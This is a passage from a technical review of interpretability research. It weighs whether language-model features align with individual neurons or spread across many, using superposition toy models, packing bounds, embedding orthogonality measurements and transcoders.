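The number of stored features doesn't appear in the error formula, but it does affect how many inactive features are mistaken for active ones. Suppose a model stores a million features and treats any reading above 0.5 as "present". With 100 features active, 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations of the error, and about 700 inactive features would cross the threshold by chance. With 30 active, 0.5 is 5.8 standard deviations, and the expected number falls to well below one. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

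The calculation also assumes that the overlaps have random signs. If 100 active features all overlapped feature $j$ by +0.1, the error would be 10, not 0.16. Features that tend to occur together would therefore need more careful placement than features that never do.

These formulas do not depend on which axes are the neurons. If $R$ is any rotation, then $(Ru)\cdot(Rv)=u\cdot v$, so rotating the whole space leaves every cosine, packing count and interference term unchanged. A randomly rotated set of axes is as nearly orthogonal to other directions as the neuron axes are. Near-orthogonality alone is therefore not evidence for or against neurons. The nonlinearity sets the neuron axes apart, and Arora and colleagues use it, rather than the number of dimensions, to explain why hidden activations give smaller circuits than layer outputs.

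### Splitting up an exponentially large space

The volume of a layer's activation space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Even if each of 14,336 neurons could only be on or off, there would be about $10^{4{,}315}$ combinations, too many for anyone to understand a network by going through them. Olah calls this the curse of dimensionality, and it is why he wants activations divided, like a computer's memory, into pieces that people can understand independently.

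Real inputs occupy only a small part of the space, but Olah argues that this part is still very high-dimensional for the tasks people care about. For example, an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side of the frame. He mentions ways to avoid the problem, such as studying toy networks with few inputs or describing a network's behaviour only near one input. In attention-only transformers, which have no feed-forward layers, researchers can describe all the operations in terms of the model's inputs and outputs and skip the intermediate activations. None of these methods provides a general account of a full-sized model.

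This is a convincing argument that some decomposition is necessary, but it does not show that the parts must be neurons. Olah thinks neurons are often the right parts, while Bricken and colleagues use the same growth in volume to justify splitting activations into learned directions that are not neurons. A random rotation would also turn the layer into 14,336 separate numbers, so a decomposition helps only if its parts can be understood independently.

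If the meaning of each piece depended on the state of all the others, a researcher would again have to tabulate combinations. In a feed-forward layer, neurons avoid this problem better than rotated coordinates do on the input side, but not on the output side. The output matrix is linear, so contributions to the layer's output add up in any coordinates. On the input side, a rotated coordinate mixes the activations of thousands of neurons.

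The layer computes each neuron independently, but that does not make each one independently understandable, which is what Olah asks for. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and Korean text has a simple formula, but its activation is ambiguous until one looks at other neurons. The volume argument favours neurons only if it is combined with either the symmetry argument or evidence that individual neurons have clear meanings. It favours learned directions only if there is evidence that those directions have clearer meanings and reconstruct the layer well enough to replace it.

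### Strong overlap as evidence of alignment

If a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.008 with a neuron, a direction with a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to be random. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* makes a similar argument about the residual stream. A feature in a random direction would contribute about $1/\sqrt d$ of its magnitude to each of the $d$ coordinates, so consistently extreme values in a few coordinates suggest that something in the model or its training makes those coordinates special. In a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates whose absolute value at some point exceeded 6, a threshold for the extreme tails.

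The researchers also wanted a test that did not depend on a threshold, so they measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. If every feature lay in a random direction, the activation vector would be a sum of random vectors, and its coordinates would follow a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and a fixed random rotation brought it almost exactly to 3. A high value is evidence against arbitrary axes, but the researchers point out that a value of 3 would not prove the axes arbitrary, because features whose own strengths followed a bell curve could also produce it.

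In high dimensions, a search through many neurons is very unlikely to find a close match by luck. The highest cosine between one random direction and 14,336 neurons is about 0.034, and for a million random directions it is still only about 0.055. A cosine of 0.3 is far higher than a search would find by chance.

The weak point is the null model, the description of what one would see if the neuron axes were not special. The calculation assumes that directions spread evenly around zero, which real activations do not do. Consider a ReLU layer where each neuron's input is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero, which leaves an average activation of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, and an average squared activation of $1/2$. The activation vectors for two completely unrelated inputs then have a cosine of about

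$$\frac{n\,(1/\sqrt{2\pi})^2}{n/2}=\frac1\pi\approx0.32$$

That is nearly 40 times the 0.008 expected for random directions, and the only reason is that ReLU activations are never negative. The effect may be much weaker in gated layers, whose activations can be positive or negative.

Neurons also differ in how large their activations are. Suppose the activations in a layer of 14,336 neurons are random noise, but 1% of the neurons produce values ten times larger than the rest. Those 143 neurons would hold about half of the activation vector's squared length, whereas a null model that gives every neuron the same scale predicts that it takes 1,780. An observer could mistake this for strong alignment with individual neurons. In a SwiGLU layer, the scale of each neuron's activations is also arbitrary. One could make a single neuron's activations 100 times larger and its write vector 100 times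 smaller without changing the layer's output, and almost every activation vector would then overlap strongly with that neuron's direction. A claim about overlap in such a layer means little until someone fixes a scale for each neuron, for example by its standard deviation on ordinary text or the length of its write vector.

The Arabic script feature found by Bricken and colleagues shows how much the null model matters. Their sparse autoencoder represents it as a unit vector over 512 neurons, with 27 coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude. They offer this as one sign that the feature is not simply a neuron, along with the fact that only one neuron had any Arabic text among its top 20 examples. But a random unit vector in 512 dimensions would have only about 12 coefficients that large, so the feature is spread over many neurons yet more concentrated than a random direction. This extra concentration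 may not reflect a special link between those neurons and Arabic, because training an autoencoder to reconstruct uneven activations favors larger coefficients on neurons with larger activations.

A better null model would keep the statistics of the real activations and scramble only their relation to the axes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) does something close to this. It multiplies recorded activations by a random matrix and compares single neurons with the resulting mixtures.

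A cosine of 0.3 between a direction and a neuron can be overwhelming evidence that their overlap is not random, but the neuron is still a poor stand-in for the direction because it accounts for only 9% of the direction's squared length. Weak overlap is also ambiguous. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* points out that activations that depend on a privileged basis may avoid its axes instead of gathering on them. Alignment with an axis shows that something has favoured that axis, but not that the model computes along it. The residual stream's coordinates, for example, stand out in trained models although no nonlinearity acts on them separately.

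### Room for features away from the neurons

The packing bound shows that features could lie in directions spread across neurons, but not that they do. A space of a few thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number of almost orthogonal directions, so a network need not place its features on the few thousand neuron axes. But if a layer has no more features than neurons, giving each feature its own neuron avoids interference entirely. The argument for spread-out features must also assume that there are more useful features than neurons, that few of them are active together, and that training finds a way to pack them into almost orthogonal directions. Experiments with toy models of superposition bear on the last assumption.

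The packing count also fits some parts of the model better than others. It considers all directions equally available, which is reasonable for the residual stream. The activations of a ReLU layer cannot be negative, and two vectors without negative entries are orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both. To keep two activation patterns nearly orthogonal in such a layer, the network has to use mostly different neurons for each. There is still plenty of room. If every pattern used its own random 1% of 14,336 neurons equally, two patterns would typically have a cosine of only 0.01, and the number of possible patterns is astronomical. But each pattern would then involve about 143 neurons, far fewer than the 1,780 that hold half the squared length of a random direction. Here near-orthogonality does depend on the choice of axes, because the ReLU has already ruled out most directions, and it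 pushes towards partial alignment. (Feature directions measured relative to the average activation can still have negative coefficients. The three largest coefficients of the Arabic feature are all negative.)

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a model can read its features with dot products even if they are not nearly orthogonal. For example, a model could store one feature as $(1,0)$ and another as $(1,0.1)$, which are only 6 degrees apart. If it reads the first with the vector $(1,-10)$ and the second with $(0,10)$, each reading gives exactly 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other. The vector $(1,-10)$ is almost at right angles to the feature it reads. But the reading vectors are about ten units long, so they can magnify noise in the activations tenfold. The paper also shows that if both the stored vectors and the reading vectors must have lengths close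 to 1, different features must be approximately orthogonal. So the case for near-orthogonal features requires both linear readout and some limit on these lengths, for example because a model needs to tolerate noise.

Some of the overlap between features that the packing argument treats as a drawback may be useful to the model. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the view that models use the angles between important features to encode how they are related, rather than making them orthogonal. It traces the idea to Hinton and colleagues, who in 1986 described automatic generalisation as an advantage of distributed representations. If the features for "cat" and "dog" overlap, whatever the model learns about one partly carries over to the other. Even if overlap helps in this way, that gives no reason to expect the features to lie on individual neurons.

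### Near-orthogonality in trained models

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) measured how close to orthogonal the token embeddings are in dozens of open models. The residual stream starts from these embeddings. For each model, Guha computed the cosine between every pair of embeddings and estimated $\varepsilon$, the overlap allowed between unrelated tokens, as the mean plus two standard deviations. Pairs with cosines well above $\varepsilon$ tend to be related, such as "cat" and "cats".

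The models fell into two distinct groups. In most of the larger ones, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, the cosines clustered near zero and $\varepsilon$ was below 0.1. In the other group, which was mostly smaller models, $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.2 and the average cosine was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the models in this second group use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token, but that does not fully explain the split. An average cosine of 0.3 means that the embeddings, scaled to unit length, share a common component that accounts for about 30% of their squared length. The remainders might still be nearly orthogonal to each other, so a high $\varepsilon$ does not rule out that these models use near-orthogonal directions. Guha leaves open whether they use such directions for features.

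Within the low group, Guha found that wider models tended to have a smaller $\varepsilon$, and suggested that they may favour stable representations over raw capacity. However, random vectors also become more orthogonal as the dimension grows. With an average cosine of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, they have an $\varepsilon$ of $2/\sqrt n$:

| Model | Width of residual stream | $\varepsilon$ measured by Guha | $\varepsilon$ for random vectors | Ratio |
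|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |

In these four models the embeddings are less orthogonal than random vectors of the same width, and the ratio of their $\varepsilon$ to that of the random vectors grows with width. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 dimensions, but random vectors would have the same $\varepsilon$ in only about 1,700. The downward trend in $\varepsilon$ is therefore poor evidence that wide models keep directions apart more than their width alone would.

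Guha also argues that training packs directions more tightly than chance allows. Llama 2 7B has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0645, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With these numbers, Guha's version of the packing formula, which has a constant fitted to random vectors, gives only 277 directions. The comparison fails because the formula concerns the largest cosine in a set, whereas some pairs exceed Guha's $\varepsilon$. The same calculation for 32,000 random vectors, whose $\varepsilon$ would be 0.031, would give about four directions.

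A separate experiment in the paper is more informative. Guha started with between 2,000 and 32,000 random vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions and used gradient descent to push the closest pairs apart. The results fitted the formula

$$M\le n\,e^{n\varepsilon^2/1.293}$$

with an average error of 7.9%. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this puts the largest cosine at about 0.025, compared with about 0.09 for random vectors, so deliberate optimisation can do much better than chance. Llama 2 7B's embeddings are not close to that arrangement, since some pairs exceed even 0.0645. That is unsurprising, because next-token prediction gives the model no direct reason to spread its vocabulary out as far as possible.

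Using a four-constant version of the formula, Guha estimates that Llama 2 7B has room for about 40 million near-orthogonal directions. The one-constant version above gives about 2.2 billion. Both versions fit the experimental data well, but both estimates are more than a thousand times the size of the largest set Guha optimised. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable, that capacity is only an upper bound on what a model could use, and that the step from embeddings to features is a hypothesis. The most direct test would be to measure the intermediate activations, which Guha leaves to future work. That test would still not show how the features are oriented relative to the neurons, because it would measure the residual stream, where rotating the axes leaves the cosines unchanged.

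## The case for features spread across many neurons

The view that concepts are patterns of activity over many units is older than the transformer. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set it out in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). On his account, a concept that people can name corresponds to a pattern over a large number of units, each with a much finer-grained meaning than the concept.

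Suppose a network has four units and represents each concept by activating two of them. Four units form six pairs, so the network can represent six concepts. Each concept has its own pair, but each unit helps represent three unrelated concepts. The code is reliable only if concepts rarely occur together, because combinations can be ambiguous. If the concept on units 1 and 2 occurs with the one on units 3 and 4, all four units are active, but the concepts on 1 and 3 and on 2 and 4 would together produce the same pattern.

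Smolensky later pointed out, in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, that training never specifies what values a network's hidden units should take. This is also true of a transformer's neurons, since training scores only the predicted tokens. Neurons can therefore mix concepts, but that doesn't show that they will. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues are the best-known attempt to work out when neurons mix concepts.

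### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Elhage and colleagues generated artificial data, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each feature $x_j$ is zero with some fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. It also has an importance $I_j$, which says how much errors on it count. A small network compresses the whole list $x$ into a hidden vector $h$ with fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

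$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b),\qquad L=\sum_j I_j\,(x_j-x'_j)^2$$

Column $W_j$ is the direction that stores feature $j$, and the network reads the feature back with the same vector. Training minimises the average of $L$ over many inputs.

Without the ReLU, the average loss behaves like

$$\sum_j I_j\,(1-|W_j|^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Every overlap costs something, whether positive or negative, and a network without the ReLU never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, the loss when only feature $i$ is active, at strength 1, is

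$$I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(|W_i|^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{j\neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2$$

A negative overlap now adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU sets the negative reading to zero, and a negative bias can remove the effect of small positive overlaps too. As features become rarer, a larger share of the nonempty inputs contain just one feature, so this formula determines more of the total loss.

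The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions, as $+1$ and $-1$. Let both have importance 1 and be active with probability $p$. Dropping a feature gives an average squared error equal to its variance, $p/3-p^2/4$. Storing both causes errors only when both are active, and the average squared error is $p^2/3$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. At $p=0.1$ the error is 0.003, compared with 0.031 for dropping a feature. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing gives a lower importance-weighted error only when $p$ is below 16%, because storing the second feature also adds error to the first.

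When Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances, they found a similarly sharp switch between the two strategies. At least one other outcome is possible. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for a version without biases. If both features are important and often active, the two weights can settle near 0.71, so the network stores little more than the sum of the features.

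### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

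The ReLU allows a pentagon to store all five features with less error than storing two and dropping three. Assuming equally important features, no biases, and one feature active at a time at strength 1, the errors can be calculated directly. In a pentagon of unit vectors, each feature has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Without the ReLU, the squared errors over all five features add up to 7.5, compared with 3 for storing two features and dropping three. Shortening the pentagon's vectors can reduce its total error to 3, but no lower. With the ReLU, the −0.81 outputs become zero, and the pentagon's total error is 0.95. This is only slightly better than two opposite pairs with one feature dropped, which have a total error of 1. In the trained networks, making one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others was enough to change the pentagon into two pairs.

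A negative bias could also remove the 0.31 readings. Vectors of length 1.2 with a bias of −0.45 return 1 for an active feature and 0 for its neighbours, but a feature at half strength would then read 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks had only a slight negative bias, a compromise between the two errors.

In a larger model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed many small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, and different groups were at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat arrangement is partly specific to the toy model.

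None of these results is about neurons yet, because no nonlinearity acts on the hidden vector $h$. Its axes are therefore no more privileged than those of the residual stream.

### When the hidden layer has neurons

Elhage and colleagues changed the hidden layer to $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ to give it a privileged basis. They used ten features of declining importance and five neurons. At each sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

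| How often each feature is active | Neurons with a single feature | What the remaining neurons store |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | nothing, as there are none left |
| About 20–50% | 3 | 3 features on 2 neurons |
| 15% | 2 | 5 features on 3 neurons |
| 12% | 1 | 6 features on 4 neurons |
| 5–8% | 0 | 8 features on 5 neurons |
| 4% or less | 0 | 10 features on 5 neurons |

The incentive to align features with single neurons now competes with the shortage of neurons, which favors sharing. When features are common, sharing would cause frequent collisions, so features align with single neurons. As features become rarer, sharing causes fewer collisions and more features fit. The three features on two neurons are arranged like the plural subject, Korean text and HTTP request in the first section. In the last row, each feature occupies a pair of neurons, as in the four-unit code above, and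 five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

The last row supports the view that features share neurons, but not the stronger view that features ignore the neuron axes. Every neuron represents more than one feature, yet no feature lies in a random direction. Each feature uses two neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call partial alignment.

It also has a flaw, which Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Copying the input does not require a nonlinearity, so the hidden ReLU only gets in the way. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. A better test would use a task that the network cannot do without its neurons.

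### Computing with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, with the features now ranging from −1 to 1. This takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

They then gave a network 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. When each feature was active at least 30% of the time, every neuron was dedicated to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 0.1%, all of them were highly mixed, but the network still computed useful approximations. At intermediate frequencies, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay dedicated while others were shared.

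Elhage and colleagues described one way two features can share a neuron. Suppose the neuron has input weights of 2 and −½ for the two features, and output weights of ½ and 2. If only the first feature is active, at 1, the activation is 2. The neuron adds the correct 1 to the first output, but also adds 4 to the second, which should be zero. If only the second feature is active, at −1, the activation is ½, and the neuron adds the correct 1 to the second output and an unwanted ¼ to the first. Another neuron, active when the first feature is positive, corrects the larger error by subtracting at least 4 from the second output, and the final ReLU sets any negative result to zero. If both features are active at once, this second neuron can suppress a correct output, so the method also depends on sparsity.

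No single neuron here computes the second feature's absolute value. From results like this, Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser networks in which each feature has its own neuron. If they are right, a list of what each physical neuron responds to would describe how the features are compressed rather than what the network is computing with them. In the toy models, the researchers chose the features themselves, so the features are more than a convenient interpretation.

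### How many functions can share a layer

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the number of extra features was modest. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how far sharing could go in principle. In their main task, a layer receives $N$ features, each on or off, and must compute for every pair whether both are on. One neuron can handle one pair, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. Using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

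Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron is active when at least two of its features are on. The average output of the neurons connected to both $A$ and $B$ indicates whether both features are on. If there are 10,000 neurons and each feature connects to a random 10% of them, about 100 neurons connect to both $A$ and $B$. When only $A$ and $B$ are on, all 100 output 1, so the average is 1. When only $A$ and $C$ are on, about ten of the 100 also connect to $C$ and output 1, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0. These errors stay small as long as few features are on at once.

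This is the clearest case for the spread-out view. The nonlinearity still acts on single neurons, as the symmetry argument requires, but each neuron turns on when at least two features on an arbitrary list are on. Describing the layer neuron by neuron would take 10,000 of these lists, whereas in terms of features, the layer simply computes the AND of every pair. The architectural claim from the first section therefore holds here, but the computational claim fails.

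In theory, sharing neurons between features requires far fewer neurons when the number of features $N$ is very large. For a fixed number of active features and a permitted error $\varepsilon$, the number of neurons needs to grow only as $(\log N)^8/\varepsilon^2$ if each input feature has its own coordinate. If the input features overlap too, it grows as $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. But Shi and colleagues note that for a million features, the eighth power of the base-2 logarithm is about $2.5\times10^{10}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a constant factor of 1, that would be $2.5\times10^{12}$ neurons, five times as many as giving each pair of features its own neuron would take. The theorem therefore does not establish that sharing saves neurons at realistic sizes, although constructions that need fewer neurons may exist.

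In a deep network, small errors in one layer can also grow in the next. Hänni and colleagues add layers between steps of the computation to clean up the representation. They argue that with these layers, a network about $N^{2/3}$ neurons wide (ignoring sparsity and logarithmic factors) could emulate a circuit $N$ features wide on nearly all sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues call this argument a proof sketch.

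Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, sought a limit on how many features a network of a given width can compute. Their argument counts how many different functions the weights must be able to specify. For example, an architecture that can put a million on-or-off features into any chosen order must be able to specify 1,000,000! orders, and it takes about 18.5 million bits to pick one. A square matrix of 8-bit weights with $n$ rows holds $8n^2$ bits, so a network with one such matrix must be at least 1,520 neurons wide, however it uses them.

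The same reasoning applies to computing any chosen list of $N$ pairwise ANDs. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision, the network needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{N\log N}$ neurons. Equivalently, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features, although the number they can store is exponential in $n$. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of how many features a network computes. The bound allows far more features than neurons, but it contradicts the popular inference that exponentially many near-orthogonal directions give a network exponentially many working features.

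They also built networks that come close to the lower bound, with on the order of $\sqrt N\log N$ neurons and no errors. For inputs that feed only a few outputs, the construction gives each output its own random set of neurons, an "output channel", and routes the output's two inputs there. The construction assumes that at most two features are active at a time. For $v$ active features, the number of neurons rises by a factor of about $v2^v\log N$, and with ten active features $v2^v$ is 10,240. A language model processing an ordinary word presumably has more than ten features active, so the exact construction is not a realistic design for one. The lower bound applies only to an architecture that must handle every function in a family. A network that always computes the same function can be smaller, which is why Hänni and colleagues' layer for all pairs can be narrower than the bound without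 contradicting it.

### Whether training finds these solutions

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Hänni and colleagues make this somewhat more plausible by proving that a wide enough layer with random weights already allows every pairwise AND to be read out linearly. But if even random weights yield a readable "$A$ and $B$", then finding that direction in a trained model does not show that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues raise this concern about sparse autoencoders.

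Researchers have recently looked for shared computation in small trained networks, but one apparent example did not hold up. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions, one per feature, and got a lower loss than computing only 50 of them perfectly would give. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the inputs into the target outputs. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

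In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a similar network on the unmixed task but penalised the fourth power of each error instead of the square. This change favours sharing neurons among features. Suppose that dropping a feature leaves an error of 1, and that sharing neurons among all 100 features leaves an error of 0.8 on each. Under squared error, the total loss is 50 if the network drops 50 features and 64 if it shares. With fourth powers, dropping 50 features still gives a loss of 50, but sharing gives about 41.

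The researchers' network handled only half the features when trained on squared error, but it handled all of them when trained on the fourth power of the error. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the network's top output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. The outputs were only about 81% of the correct size, but the results are still good evidence that training can produce the kind of shared code the theory describes.

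Other small networks have learned different codes. Adler and Shavit say that later work found output channels in toy networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which uses Hänni and colleagues' all-pairs task with separate inputs and outputs, reports dense circuits that spread each AND as widely as possible across the available neurons. The amount of spreading thus depends on the task and the loss. Language models train on the log-probability of the next token rather than a squared or fourth-power error, so these experiments cannot settle how widely features are spread in language models.

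### What to look for in a real model

The spread-out view predicts that how closely a feature in a language model aligns with a single neuron depends on how common and important the feature is. Within a single layer, common, useful features should often have neurons to themselves, while rare ones should share. Some combination of neurons should detect a rare feature better than the best single neuron does, and ablating one shared neuron should slightly damage many features.

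When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that never occurred together, the networks tended to represent those features in opposite directions, where interference between them does no harm. A mixed neuron should therefore combine features that rarely occur together, such as Korean text and HTTP requests. If most mixed neurons combined features that regularly appear in the same sentence, that would be evidence against the view that features are spread across many neurons.

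In the absolute-value networks, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations almost always came from the main feature, while their weaker activations had many sources. If real neurons are like this, researchers who look only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly will overestimate how specific it is to one feature. Elhage and colleagues also expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which can add neurons for rare situations without running them on every token.

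*Toy Models of Superposition* lists several known facts as support for its theory. Real networks contain both clean and mixed neurons, and in the image classifier InceptionV1 the proportion of mixed neurons rises in later layers, where features are probably rarer. But researchers knew these facts before they built the toy models, and mixed neurons can have other causes. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showing that, even when a network has at least as many neurons as features, a random starting point can put two features on one neuron, and a penalty that favours sparse activations can keep them there. Finding a mixed neuron is therefore a weak test of the theory. A much better test is whether mixing varies with how often features occur and which ones occur together, because accidental sharing gives no obvious reason to expect either pattern.

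### Do the toy models assume their conclusion?

The main objection is that Elhage and colleagues built their result into the experiment. They chose to have more features than dimensions, made the features sparse and independent, and rewarded the network for reconstructing every one, so it is not surprising that the network packed them together. Real features occur in groups (fur, ears and eyes, for example), and nobody has an independent list of a language model's features to check that they outnumber its neurons.

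The assumptions allow superposition but do not guarantee it, and the experiments identify when it appears. Given the same kind of data, networks without the ReLU did not use superposition, and neither did networks whose features were usually active.

Elhage and colleagues also tested features that were not independent. When features always switched on together, the networks put them at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there was not. With two bundles of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each bundle were almost perfectly orthogonal, so nearly all the overlap was between bundles. The network still used superposition, but a researcher who studied inputs from only one bundle would hardly have noticed it.

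Another experiment used three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. When the features were active 5% of the time or less, all six had separate directions. As they became more common, the pairs began to merge, and above about 25% each pair had collapsed into one direction that represented the combination. Correlation therefore reduces the amount of packing. It also changes how the features are arranged. Shi and colleagues cite later work by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which correlated data produced clusters and cycles instead of the tidy polygons.

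The argument depends most on its remaining assumption, that features are sparse. Shi and colleagues report a related model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) in which sharing dimensions helps only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature that is nonzero with probability $p$, and then equally likely to be 1 or −1, has a kurtosis of $1/p$, so it must be active less than a third of the time. Many features of language easily meet this condition. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. Language models contain information about such people, and reserving a neuron for each would be wasteful. But Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

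Both views could be right if models represent common features mostly in single neurons and rare ones across many. Test results would then depend heavily on which features were tested. Arora and colleagues found small neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement, which involves grammatical number, a feature relevant in almost every English sentence. On the spread-out view, such a common feature should also have neurons largely to itself, so those circuits are only weak evidence against that view. Features that appear once in 100,000 tokens would be a harder test of the single-neuron view.

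## The case that neither neurons nor fixed directions are the right units

Neurons and feature directions both divide up a feed-forward layer's hidden activations, but the rest of the model receives only the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than those activations. Some researchers therefore look for the units in the layer's input-output function or its weights. Others start from groups of neurons, or doubt that everything a model does can be broken down into such units.

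### The layer as an input-output function

In an online discussion, a reader of Bricken and colleagues' work on sparse autoencoders argued that neurons are an implementation detail. A dictionary of features may show what a feed-forward layer contributes to the model without showing what each neuron contributes to the layer, because each neuron probably takes part in many unrelated features. The reader saw no harm in this, since anything in the activations that does not reach the residual stream cannot affect the model's output.

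This viewpoint can help explain features that seem strange when described only by their inputs. Bricken and colleagues found one that responds to the word "the" in materials science writing. It also makes words such as "magnetic" and "scattering" more likely to come next, which is clearly useful for prediction. Their model had only one layer, so the feed-forward output affected the prediction directly. In a deep model most layers also act through later ones, and the reader conceded that features there cannot all serve to make particular next words more likely.

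Different neurons can indeed compute the same function. Suppose two ReLU neurons have opposite read vectors, $r$ and $-r$, and opposite write vectors, $w$ and $-w$. Together they add $(r\cdot x)\,w$ for every input. If a second pair does the same with $r'$ and $w'$, the four neurons add

$$(r\cdot x)w+(r'\cdot x)w'=\tfrac12\big[((r+r')\cdot x)(w+w')+((r-r')\cdot x)(w-w')\big]$$

so four neurons with quite different read vectors could replace them. The symmetry argument for neurons does not exclude this, because it concerns changes that preserve the output for any weights, and these weights are special. Ordinarily, though, the layer's output changes slope wherever a ReLU neuron switches on. Someone who knew only the input-output function could in principle locate most of the neurons from those changes, so it goes too far to call them a mere implementation detail.

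The method that suits this view is the transcoder, a second, wider layer that researchers train to produce the original layer's output from the original layer's input, with few units active at a time:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex+b),\qquad \mathrm{FF}(x)\approx Dz+c$$

Each transcoder feature $j$ has a read vector $e_j$, which is a row of $E$, and a write vector $d_j$, which is a column of $D$. If feature $i$ in an earlier layer is active at strength $z_i$, it contributes $z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$ to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer (ignoring normalisation). For example, if $z_i=3$ and $d_i\cdot e_j=0.4$, the contribution is 1.2. Only $z_i$ depends on the text, so a researcher can work out from the weights alone which features could influence which. Tracing an SAE feature through a layer is harder, because it typically involves very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

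Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and how easily people could interpret the features. Researchers have since made much larger transcoders. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses ones with 163,840 features per layer for the Qwen-3 models.

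*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test with a known answer, using a transformer whose feed-forward output is by design a sum of a few write vectors, one per active neuron. The researchers trained an SAE on the layer's output and a transcoder on its input-output function. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower, and the average cosine between the true write vectors and their closest matches was 52.6% higher. This is expected because the SAE uses only the output, where the write vectors overlap, while the transcoder also uses the input that switched each neuron on. Since the correct answer in this test was a list of neurons, the result is good evidence that transcoders can find neurons when few are active, but it gives little reason to abandon neurons as the unit.

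### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

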